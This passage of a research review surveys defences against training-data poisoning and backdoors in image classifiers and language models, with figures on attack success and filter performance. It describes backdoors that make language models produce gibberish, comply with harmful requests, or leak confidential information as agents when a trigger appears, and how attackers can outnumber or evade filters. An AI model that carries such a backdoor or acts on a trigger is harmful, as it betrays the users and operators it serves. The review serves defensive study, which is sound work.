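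The trade-off also matters little for mislabelled stickers. Weng and colleagues report that these already succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet with ordinary training, so adversarial training could hardly raise their success rate. The meta-review from NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, suggested the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and so tend to pick up triggers that agree with the label.

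Adversarial training can stop a backdoor that uses false labels. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), the backdoor succeeded every time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the adversarially trained network misclassified 7% of its training examples, compared with 1% for the ordinary one, which suggests that it didn't learn most of the false labels. This makes sense if the trigger fits within the defender's perturbation budget. Adversarial training teaches the network to classify a clean frog as a frog after any change within the budget, including the addition of the trigger, while the poisoned copy teaches it to classify the same picture as a truck. When clean frogs greatly outnumber poisoned ones, the network learns the correct label. This conflict doesn't arise if the image with the trigger is correctly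 labelled.

A bright square exceeds the usual perturbation budget, so the type of perturbation matters. Gao and colleagues found that training on images with moved pixels defeats patches, while training on small changes in pixel values defeats faint triggers. They then combined the two. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the photographs patched and mislabelled, the combination cut attack success from 100% to 2.60%. Across seven backdoors, average attack success fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, but average clean accuracy also fell, from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

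Gao and colleagues also tested whether random movements of the pixels would work, since they take much less computation to produce than adversarial ones. This is close to using a random spatial filter on the training data. Against a patch trigger on correctly labelled images, random movements left attack success at 44.98%, compared with about 3% for adversarial movements at similar clean accuracy. Larger random movements reduced attack success to 9.89%, with clean accuracy at 80.49%.

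The change in features can also defeat detectors that look for poisoned photographs by the way they activate a trained network. Weng and colleagues tried two of these detectors on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, using an attack that put stickers on correctly labelled photographs. The detectors did about as well as removing photographs from the target class at random. When half of the class was poisoned, about half of the photographs they removed were poisoned, and when a tenth was poisoned, about a tenth were.

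## What do filters that inspect the whole training set add?

A filter built for test-time attacks examines one photograph at a time, without a label to compare it with. It can't detect that 499 other photographs carry the same patch, or that many harmless-looking examples together push the network towards the same mistake. A company cleaning its training data has the labels and the whole collection, so it can look for all of these signs.

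### Checking a label against its neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, designed a detector for targeted poisons made by feature collision. Such a poison might be a dog photograph with the features of one particular bird. Its label suits the picture, but most of the photographs with similar features are birds. The detector works in four steps:

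1. Pass every training photograph through a network and record its features.
2. For each photograph, find the $k$ others with the closest features.
3. Find the most common label among those $k$ neighbours.
4. Discard the photograph if its own label is a different one, and train on the rest.

The choice of $k$ matters because the poisons lie close together. If an attacker places 50 poisoned dog photographs around the bird and $k$ is 20, each poison may have only other poisons as neighbours, and the detector keeps them all. When $k$ is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can't form a majority. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ of one to two times the size of the largest class, or 5,000 to 10,000 for CIFAR-10. A much larger $k$ includes neighbours from other classes and makes the detector discard clean photographs. If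 the classes differ in size, the defender first copies photographs in the small ones until all the classes are the same size.

The claim to detect 99% of poisons comes from fine-tuning experiments on CIFAR-10. Against feature collision, the detector found 799 of 800 poisons and discarded 0.6% of the clean photographs. Against Convex Polytope, it found all 510 and discarded 4.3% of the clean photographs. The researchers used only poisons that had worked without a defence, and no attack succeeded after filtering. A simpler detector, which discards the photographs farthest from the centre of their class, found 509 of the Convex Polytope poisons but only 395 of the 800 feature-collision ones.

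These conditions favoured the method, because the network that supplied the features had been trained only on clean photographs and each attack used only 5 or 50 poisons. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse when poisons don't cluster around their target. When Hong and colleagues re-tested it with 500 poisons, it missed enough of them for Bullseye Polytope to succeed a quarter of the time.

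### Finding the direction that poisons share

A company that trains from scratch may have no clean network to supply features. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) instead uses features from a network trained on the suspect data. If that network has learned a backdoor, its features must respond to the trigger, so photographs with the trigger should differ from the rest of their class in the same direction.

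The defender trains the network and takes each class in turn. Let $R(x_i)$ be the features of photograph $x_i$ and $\hat R$ the average features of its class. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction $v$ in which the features of the class vary most. Each photograph then gets the score

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The filter removes the photographs with the highest scores from each class, and the defender trains a new network on what remains.

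The method works if the poisons are far enough from the clean examples. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, that the average features of the two groups differ by $\Delta$, and that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The gap between the groups adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance of the class along the line between them. Tran and colleagues prove that $v$ separates the groups, apart from a fraction of less than $\varepsilon$ in each, if

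$$\|\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

When 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages have to be about $7.7\sigma$ apart. At 1%, the required distance rises to about $24.5\sigma$, so rare poisons are harder to separate. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the method may work at shorter distances.

The tests used mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs with small triggers, such as planes with one grey pixel and the label "bird". Adding these planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value, which measures variation along $v$, from 1,194 to 1,613. As few as 250 poisons made the attack succeed around 90% of the time. The filter removed many of the poisons, often all of them, and after retraining the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels didn't find the poisons, presumably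 because photographs vary so much in other ways.

The defender also has to set an upper limit on the number of poisons. The filter then removes 1.5 times that number from every class, whether or not the class contains any. With a limit of 500, it would discard 7,500 of the 50,000 photographs in the running example to catch at most 500 poisons. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes a version without a fixed quota, which flags examples that score well above the average. One NeurIPS reviewer (2018) objected that Tran and colleagues hadn't tested whether unusual clean examples could mislead the algorithm.

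Researchers still use spectral signatures, for instance on models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). But the method can fail on clean-label backdoors. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests it on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers ran the filter only on the class they had poisoned and let it remove 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisons, and for one pair it found almost half. Removing 135 images at random would catch about 17 poisons on average. The paper attributes the failure to the poisons' features being too close to those of clean images.

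### When poisons outnumber clean examples

*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested spectral signatures on a public collection of 85,511 one-second sound recordings in 12 classes, mostly single words such as "left" and "stop". The attacker added a quiet clap to about 5,400 recordings of miscellaneous words and labelled them "left".

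Their own filter first trains a network on the suspect recordings with DINO, a self-supervised method that doesn't use the labels, so false labels can't distort the features it learns. The filter then sorts the recordings into 1,000 clusters by these features, finds the most common label in each cluster and discards recordings with any other label. A refined version uses the kept recordings to find features that separate the words better, then clusters all the recordings again. The table compares both versions with spectral signatures and activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups and discards the smaller one.

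| Filter | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% | 86.91% |
| Activation clustering | 4.23% | 24.39% | 99.26% | 85.28% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.27% | 43.29% | 99.51% | 70.84% |
| DINO clusters | 99.57% | 7.42% | 1.72% | 93.64% |
| DINO clusters, refined | 99.72% | 5.50% | 0.25% | 91.37% |

The comparison puts the two older filters at a disadvantage. The class "left" had only 3,577 genuine recordings, so about 60% of it was poisoned. Tran and colleagues' theorem assumes that less than half of a class is poisoned, and activation clustering treats the smaller group as the poison. The result shows that these filters fail when most of a class is poisoned, but not how well they would work on sound with fewer poisons.

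Thebaud and colleagues also found that a few dozen poisons were enough to make attack success rise sharply. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisons but left about 1,600.

When the clap was played at half volume instead of a tenth, the filter removed only 0.02% of the poisons, and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time. The loud claps probably formed their own clusters, in which "left" was the most common label. A filter that checked each recording separately might well notice such a loud noise. With no poison in the training set, the filter discarded 5.45% of the data, and accuracy fell from 94.56% to 93.76%.

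### Starting from a few confirmed poisons

*SAGE* asks the defender for 22 verified examples from the training set: two clean photographs from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on CIFAR-100 supplies the features. For each remaining photograph $i$, the filter estimates the probability of poisoning as

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j \exp\big(\tau\cdot\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)\,g_j}{\sum_j \exp\big(\tau\cdot\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)}$$

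The sums run over the verified examples, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean photograph. The similarity compares the features $z_i$ and $z_j$, and $\tau$, which is learned in training, controls how much weight the closest matches get. The filter discards a photograph when $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5. With 2 poisons and 20 clean examples, this happens only when the average weight of the poisons is at least ten times that of the clean examples.

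The paper compares SAGE with several other defences. EPIC repeatedly discards examples whose training gradients (the changes each example would make to the network) are unlike those of other examples. Meta-Sift ranks photographs by how likely they are to be clean, and in this test it discarded the 1,000 it ranked lowest. The table shows results for 500 poisons at 16/255, averaged over 20 runs.

| Defence | Bullseye Polytope: poisons found / photographs discarded | Attack success | Gradient matching: poisons found / photographs discarded | Attack success |
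|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | – | 95% |
| SAGE | 496 / 832 | 0% | 480 / 897 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 176 / 363 | 0% | 39 / 225 | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 84 / 1,000 | 35% | 51 / 1,000 | 40% |
| EPIC | 481 / 9,237 | 15% | 60 / 20,174 | 5% |

SAGE finds the most poisons for the number of photographs it discards. Deep k-NN found between 19 and 219 of the 500 poisons (4% to 44%) across the CIFAR-10 settings, compared with 99% in the original experiments. Those experiments used fewer poisons, which may partly explain the difference. Their feature-collision poisons also contained a faint copy of the target picture, which may have made them easier to find.

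The attack success rates for gradient matching are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell from 94.9% without a defence to between 87.9% and 90.5% with one, whether the defence had discarded 225 photographs or 20,174, so the loss of data was probably not the main cause. Some other difference in the retraining may have lowered accuracy and also helped to stop the attacks. Retraining the network in the same way without discarding anything would help to test this. The Bullseye Polytope results are more convincing, because SAGE lowered accuracy there by less than one percentage point.

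SAGE does less well against clean-label backdoors. It cut attack success from 91.2% to 13.1% for Narcissus. For three versions of Wicked Oddities, which selects the most useful photographs to poison, it cut success from around 90% or more to between 27.2% and 46.2%. Activation clustering cut Narcissus to 4.3% but left the three Wicked Oddities attacks at about 89% or higher. Another detector, FLARE, brought all four attacks to about 10% or lower, but accuracy fell to around 50%.

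On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons, and attack success fell from 30% to 10%. That is a drop from six successes to two in 20 runs, which could be chance.

### The price of verified examples

Some other defences need far more trusted data than these twenty-two examples. According to *SAGE*, some need 100 or 1,000 clean examples, and De-Pois uses 10,000 for CIFAR-10. But the two confirmed poisons may take a lot of work to find. If 1% of the photographs are poisoned, an inspector who never makes a mistake would have to examine about 200 to find two. *SAGE* cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with faint perturbations. At that rate, an inspector would have to examine more than 1,400 photographs. The method therefore seems best suited to a company that has already traced some poisons after an incident.

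The clean examples should also cover every class. When the researchers picked them at random, the filter discarded between 1,500 and 2,200 clean photographs, compared with about 200 for a balanced set. They didn't test what happens if one of the supposedly clean examples is poisoned, which can ruin other defences of this kind.

### Looking for joint influence

Each of these filters looks for a particular trace, such as a label that disagrees with its neighbours, and an attacker may be able to hide it. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a small set of poisons can change what the model learns from a much larger clean dataset only by pushing it in the same direction often enough. Measuring that push directly would require training the model, so *TraceGuard* looks for patterns that such poisons are likely to leave in the data.

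TraceGuard works on pictures paired with text, such as captions. It uses the public model CLIP to turn pictures and texts into features that it can compare. One of its six measurements takes the ten pictures most similar to picture $i$ and averages how closely their texts match the text of $i$:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in N_i} t_i\cdot t_j$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of those ten pictures, and $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the features of the two texts. The product $t_i\cdot t_j$ is larger when the texts are more alike. If an attacker adds "a banana on the table" to the captions of many unrelated pictures, each of those captions will differ from the captions of similar pictures, so its $S$ will be low. A second measurement does the same with pictures and texts swapped. The other measurements include how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and how much $S$ rises when the filter deletes a phrase.

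Unusual clean examples can also score highly on one measurement. TraceGuard therefore combines its six measurements into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in the top 10%. It looks for a group with much higher counts than the rest, then adjusts the group using any uncommon phrases its members share. The size of this group determines how much data to discard, so the defender doesn't have to guess how many examples are poisoned.

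The researchers tested 19 attack configurations and compared TraceGuard with filters that judge each pair separately. These included CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its text, and VDC, which uses a vision-language model to look for inconsistencies. Each cell gives the share of poisons removed, with the share of clean data removed in brackets.

| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | TraceGuard |
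|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% (4.6%) | 98.4% (31.0%) | 100% (4.5%) |
| C² Attack | 1.1% (5.1%) | 18.3% (25.2%) | 99.6% (4.0%) |
| Shadowcast | 0% (5.2%) | 14.0% (23.4%) | 100% (7.4%) |
| BadMLLM | 6.5% (4.4%) | 11.6% (7.8%) | 99.5% (16.2%) |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% (4.1%) | 93.8% (31.1%) | 91.3% (4.1%) |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5% (4.6%) | 46.9% (23.0%) | 98.4% (5.4%) |

This is the best evidence that comparing examples with one another helps. CLIPScore and VDC both use the text, which serves as a label, and both catch the patch backdoor. But they miss most of the poisons in attacks such as Shadowcast, where each picture and its text look plausible together.

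After retraining on the filtered data, attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations, although one of those attacks had hardly worked before filtering. For the backdoor BadCLIP++, it was 4.2%, while discarding the same number of examples at random left it above 87%. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of ToxicTextCLIP's poisons, but attack success went from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing every poison would have cut it to about 1.6%, so the few that remained were enough for the attack to succeed. Filtering worked against an attack called MP-Nav, but performance on clean inputs fell by 14 points.

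Li, Xiao and colleagues also report that TraceGuard missed BadCLIP++ poisons at all four rates they tried below 5% of the data. Many attacks in other studies poison only 1%. On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard discarded between 5% and 10% of the examples, or 20% when the data came from several sources. Attackers who know the method can sometimes evade it by varying their wording.

### Comparison with filters borrowed from test time

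Some researchers still screen training data one image at a time. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, trained classifiers to separate clean images from images altered by projected gradient descent. Their best classifier learned from as few as 100 labelled images and made no mistakes on the other 900. The classifiers did less well on images altered by the C&W attack. The altered images are ordinary adversarial examples, although the paper calls them poisoned. The study didn't train a model on the filtered data, so the result shows only that the classifier recognises a kind of perturbation it has already seen.

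| Filter | What the defender needs | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Dual filtering (test time) | Trusted images and samples of the attack | Searching for good filter sequences |
| Kernel density (test time) | A trained model and 1,000 trusted inputs | About 3 minutes for 50,000 photographs, after training the model |
| Gupta and Passerone's classifier | Labelled clean and altered images | One pass through a public model |
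| Deep k-NN | Mostly correct labels and a network trained on clean data | Comparing up to 1.25 billion pairs for 50,000 photographs |
| Spectral signatures | An upper limit on the number of poisons | An extra training run |
| DINO clusters | Labels that are correct for most of each cluster | Training a network without labels |
| SAGE | 20 clean examples and 2 confirmed poisons | 30 minutes of training once, then 4 minutes for 50,000 photographs |
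| TraceGuard | Paired text and public image and text models | Time roughly in proportion to the data, up to about 600,000 examples |

TraceGuard and spectral signatures, two filters designed for training data, need no trusted examples, whereas kernel density, a borrowed filter, needs 1,000. But the filters designed for training data need the full dataset, so a company can't use them to judge a single new photograph.

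None of the studies in this section tested an availability poison. Discarding poisoned photographs does not help when every photograph is poisoned, so compression and purification remain the better choices in that case, even though they examine each photograph separately.

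## Do text filters protect language models during training?

A large language model learns to predict text, usually in two stages. In pretraining, it is trained on billions of words, most of them from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. An attacker can poison the data for either stage, for instance by editing public web pages or contributing to a crowdsourced collection.

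The common text filters resemble the image filters. Perplexity checks and guard classifiers are detectors, and paraphrasing works like a purifier because a generative model rewrites each text. Developers mostly use these filters on prompts, the requests that people send to a finished model.

### From one prompt to a whole corpus

A perplexity check measures how improbable a text is according to a trusted language model. For a text $s$ with $n$ words,

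$$\text{PPL}(s)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to word $w_i$ after the words before it. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each word was, on average, as hard as picking from 20 equally likely words. Some attacks on chatbots add a string of near-random characters to a request, which raises the perplexity sharply.

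A guard classifier is usually a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, so that the system can refuse unsafe requests. A paraphraser rewords the request, which should preserve its meaning but may disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording.

All three can also screen a training corpus, but false alarms then remove usable training data, as they do with photographs. Guard classifiers may be less accurate on a pretraining corpus because they learn mainly from requests and answers, while much of the corpus consists of articles, forum posts and computer code.

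Paraphrasing has one advantage over image purification, which leaves false labels unchanged. In a fine-tuning example, the answer serves as the label, and because it is also text, a paraphraser can change a bad answer.

### Deleting improbable words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used perplexity to find single words. Many text backdoors at the time had a rare word such as "cf" as the trigger. Such a word doesn't fit its surroundings, so removing it should make the sentence more probable. The filter gives word $i$ the score

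$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ the perplexity without that word. It deletes every word that scores above a threshold. Suppose "I really love cf this 3D movie" has a perplexity of 500, which falls to 100 without "cf" and to 480 without "really". The scores are 400 and 20, so a threshold of 100 removes only "cf".

The researchers computed perplexity with GPT-2, a public language model from 2019, and designed the filter to run before prediction. Across five backdoors and three datasets, the filter lowered attack success by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. They also tried filtering the training data instead. The table compares the two placements for BERT, a widely used language model at the time, which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

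| Trigger | Attack success, no filter | Filter before prediction | Filter before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 38.1% | 13.3% |
| Word of medium frequency | 99.96% | 32.9% | 19.9% |
| Common word | 93.3% | 38.6% | 16.6% |
| Whole sentence | 100% | 75.6% | 97.0% |

For single-word triggers, filtering the training data worked better than filtering inputs before prediction. When used before prediction, the filter missed the rare word in about a quarter of the sentences, and the attack succeeded in all of those it missed. When used on the training data, the filter may have left too few triggers to teach the model the backdoor reliably. The advantage was less consistent on BiLSTM, an older type of network, where the medium-frequency trigger still succeeded about 51% of the time even with filtered training data.

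The filter failed against whole-sentence triggers because it deleted only some of the words. Qi and colleagues suggest that the network learned the remaining words as a trigger. The attacker's full sentence still contains those words at test time, so the backdoor works. The same can happen when an image purifier smears a patch without erasing it. BKI, an earlier method that discards whole training examples, did slightly better, but the attack still succeeded 86.5% of the time.

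Later tests were less favourable. In *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023), ONION lowered attack success by about 44 points on average and failed on IMDB, a set of long film reviews. It also slows down as texts get longer, because it recomputes perplexity after deleting each word. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports that ONION handles inserted triggers but does poorly when the trigger is a sentence structure. If every poisoned sentence follows the same grammatical template, no single word is out of place, so deleting one doesn't help.

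### Guard classifiers on training data

Guard classifiers make many errors even on the prompts they were built for. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the harmful prompts in one public test set and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the harmless ones.

New kinds of input are even harder for filters to classify. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate model overall correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones, perhaps because the public prompts had been in its training data. Poisoned data is also likely to be new to the filter. Two of the guard models sometimes produced harmful content in response to a prompt instead of classifying it.

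In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran four guard models on poisoned training data made up of records of AI agents using software tools. The poisoned records taught an agent to leak confidential information when a trigger appeared. The guard models failed to detect or prevent the leaks. The defences in the study either left the attack working or raised too many false alarms to be practical. Such records are difficult to filter partly because an action like sending data to a server may be harmful only in certain contexts.

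In 2024, OpenAI screened the datasets that customers submitted for fine-tuning GPT-4 and blocked those in which it detected harmful examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found this ineffective against poisoning, probably because a few harmful examples weren't enough to reach the threshold for blocking a dataset, and speculates that a stricter threshold would have caused many false alarms. A separate check after training blocked two models fine-tuned on fairly harmless book text with no poison in it.

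### A nearly constant number of poisons

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a huge corpus dilutes the poisoned documents that a filter misses. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

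The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but it didn't work with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the public model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to have a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

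The pretraining result is for a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and more complex behaviours may need more poisoned documents. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. The researchers also found that the pretraining backdoors didn't survive later fine-tuning in their tests, although they cite other work in which backdoors survived in larger models.

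### What this asks of a filter

A filter's miss rate is the share of poisoned documents that it lets through. If an attacker posts $N$ documents and the filter misses a share $\beta$ of them, $\beta N$ remain. Taking the 100 documents that failed as a safe number, the filter needs

$$\beta\le\frac{100}{N}$$

To let through no more than 100 poisoned documents, a filter can miss 40% of 250, but only 10% of 1,000 or 1% of 10,000. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so adding clean text doesn't help the defender. The attacker can make up for a better filter by posting more poisoned documents.

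At Llama Guard 3's miss rate of 34.9%, about 87 of 250 poisoned documents would remain, probably too few to poison the model, but 349 of 1,000 would be more than enough. This assumes that the guard model misses poison no more often than it misses harmful prompts, which there is little reason to expect. It also assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. An attacker may produce all the documents in the same way, and the filter could then catch nearly all or nearly none of them.

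The number of false alarms does depend on corpus size. Poisoned documents in these experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean documents were equally long, the smallest and largest corpora that Souly and colleagues used would give the following numbers.

| Corpus | Documents | Clean documents flagged at a 1% false positive rate | False positive rate at which half of all flagged documents are poisoned |
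|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | 3.6 million | 36,000 | 0.007% |
| 260 billion tokens | 155 million | 1.55 million | 0.00016% |

The last column assumes that the filter catches all 250 poisons. With a 1% false positive rate and the larger corpus, about one in 6,200 flagged documents would be poisoned, compared with about one in six flagged photographs in the earlier calculation for images.

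Whether this matters depends on what developers do with flagged documents. A developer with plenty of text could discard 1.55 million of 155 million documents without much loss, unless the filter disproportionately flagged valuable text, such as text in a rare language. But checking the flagged documents by hand, at one minute each, would take about 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work for one person.

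A simple perplexity check would probably detect the gibberish in these particular poisons, but it could also flag the tables, computer code and badly scanned pages in ordinary web text. Souly and colleagues mention this risk of false positives in their review of defences, but didn't test a filter.

Filtering so much text also takes a lot of computation. Since ONION deletes one word at a time, it would have to process a document of 1,680 words about 1,680 times. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports that Llama Guard took 1.54 seconds per input. At that rate, 155 million inputs would take about seven and a half years of machine time. The fastest guard model in that comparison took 0.038 seconds per input, or about 68 days in total. These times are for prompts, so long documents would probably take longer, though developers can spread the work over many machines.

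### Rewriting the training examples

A filter that rewrites every example doesn't have to decide which ones are poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt tested such a filter on fine-tuning data in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026). They point out that researchers first used paraphrasing on prompts, to break up the strings of characters that attackers append to harmful requests.

Their own method gives the rewriting model examples of harmless text to follow. For each training example, it converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar texts in a trusted collection, and puts them in front of the example. The rewriting model then produces a new version, and the developer fine-tunes only on the new versions.

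The researchers tested four public models with one to eight billion parameters. Both columns in the table give the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four models. The backdoor column also averages over five attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The other column covers a poison with no trigger, which made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general. For this poison, 2% of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were malicious.

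| Treatment of the training data | Backdoors | Poison without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Rewriting with instructions against prompt injection | 42.9% | 44.4% |
| Rewriting with general safety instructions | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Rewriting with safety instructions and harmless examples | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Paraphrasing nearly halves the success of the backdoors but does little against the poison without a trigger, and nothing for two of the four models. This is to be expected, because a faithful paraphrase of a harmful answer is still harmful. The harmless examples help because they lead the rewriting model to change the meaning.

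Even so, the best method leaves the backdoors working almost a third of the time. The image purifiers did far better against faint perturbations, which they can remove without changing what a photograph shows. In text, the trigger may be part of the content, such as a company name that a good paraphrase has to keep. The models also remained less safe than before the triggerless poisoning, when they complied with only 13.1% of harmful requests on average.

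Halloran and Bhatt prove that adding harmless examples strictly raises the probability of a harmless rewrite. The theorem doesn't establish the size of the increase, so the case for guided rewriting depends on the measurements. These are favourable on average, but a defence called CleanGen did slightly better on one of the four models. CleanGen screens words as the trained model produces them, without changing the training data. It raised the total time for training and testing from 4.7 to 33.7 minutes, while guided rewriting raised it to 6.5.

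Rewriting didn't seem to harm the models' general abilities. Paraphrasing LIMA, a standard fine-tuning set, changed average scores on seven benchmarks by −0.2% to +3.6%, and the guided version never lowered the average.

These were small fine-tuning sets, and rewriting a pretraining corpus would take far more computation. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. Having an eight-billion-parameter model read and rewrite 260 billion tokens would take about two-fifths of the computation needed to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The rewriting would probably take longer than that suggests, because generating text uses hardware less efficiently than training.

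### Poison that contains nothing harmful

Guard classifiers screen for harmful content, such as instructions for violence. Much harmful text on the web isn't poison, since nobody put it there to change a model, and poison can be text that no guard classifier is designed to flag. Halloran and Bhatt describe a published attack that makes a model respond negatively when a question mentions OpenAI. Each poisoned answer is an unfavourable remark about a company. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative answers from 0% to 40%.

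Removing harmful content is worthwhile, but a filter can remove most of it and still not prevent poisoning. A model has much less to learn from when a filter removes 90% of the documents that explain a dangerous technique. But if the same share of 5,000 poisoned documents is removed, 500 remain, twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed to poison a model.

Filtering harmful text may also do little to prevent harmful behaviour. In a test described in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text resisted later harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than unfiltered models, and they seemed more vulnerable to prompts that contained a few examples of the unwanted behaviour. The paper suggests that filtering works less well against behaviours that don't depend on precise information. Many backdoors trigger behaviours of this kind, since a model needs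 no special knowledge to produce gibberish or criticise a company.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters on poisoned examples that read like ordinary data. Their attacker contributes mathematics questions and answers that make the fine-tuned model more likely to repeat other contributors' questions. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and ran three detectors of unusual text, each set to flag 2% of the examples. They also had a language model judge the examples for quality, safety and privacy.

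The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall $R$ (the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags) as $2PR/(P+R)$. A perfect filter scores 1.

| Filter | Instruction only | Response only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 0.024 |

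Five of the ten set-ups found no poison. The best, CVDD on the responses, found 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would give about 2% for both figures. SIK on the responses did no better than chance. DATE found 40% of the poisoned instructions, but 98% of its alarms were false. The judge found only 4.1% of the poison, presumably because there was nothing wrong with the individual examples.

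Furukawa and Oprea don't report how a model behaved after training on the filtered data. But in a separate experiment, only 50 poisoned examples raised from 2.38% to 8.84% the share of questions that one model repeated almost word for word. Removing 39 of the 100 poisoned examples would leave 61, so it probably would not have stopped the attack.

Comparing examples with one another can reveal poisoned ones that look harmless on their own, as TraceGuard did for captioned pictures. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed that checks for unusual word frequencies and a language-model judge can stop standard poisoning attacks on text. But they also found that poisoning can survive both filtering and paraphrasing of the whole dataset, even when the defender knows how the attack works.

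## Do the filters hold against an attacker who knows them?

An attacker who knows that a company compresses its training photographs can compress poisoned photographs first and post only those that still work. Filters against adversarial examples have often seemed effective until someone designed an attack specifically against them.

### The record at test time

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detectors of adversarial examples. A year later, Anish Athalye and colleagues broke a series of defences, several of which transformed the input. Many of these defences only made it hard for standard attacks to calculate which changes would do harm, and the successful attacks worked around this.

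Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defences that adjust themselves to each new input. Seven of them purify the input before it reaches a classifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all seven purifiers did worse than their designers had reported. The best purifier's accuracy on attacked pictures fell from a reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as the classifier achieved without it. Another's fell from 51.02% to 3.7%. Three purifiers made the classifier slightly easier to fool. The seven also made classification 4 to 518 times slower.

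Diffusion purifiers are harder to test. To find the most harmful change, an attacker has to calculate how each pixel affects the result after every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), five steps of a two-gigabyte diffusion model can need 25 gigabytes of memory. Researchers therefore relied on approximations, which can make a purifier look better than it is.

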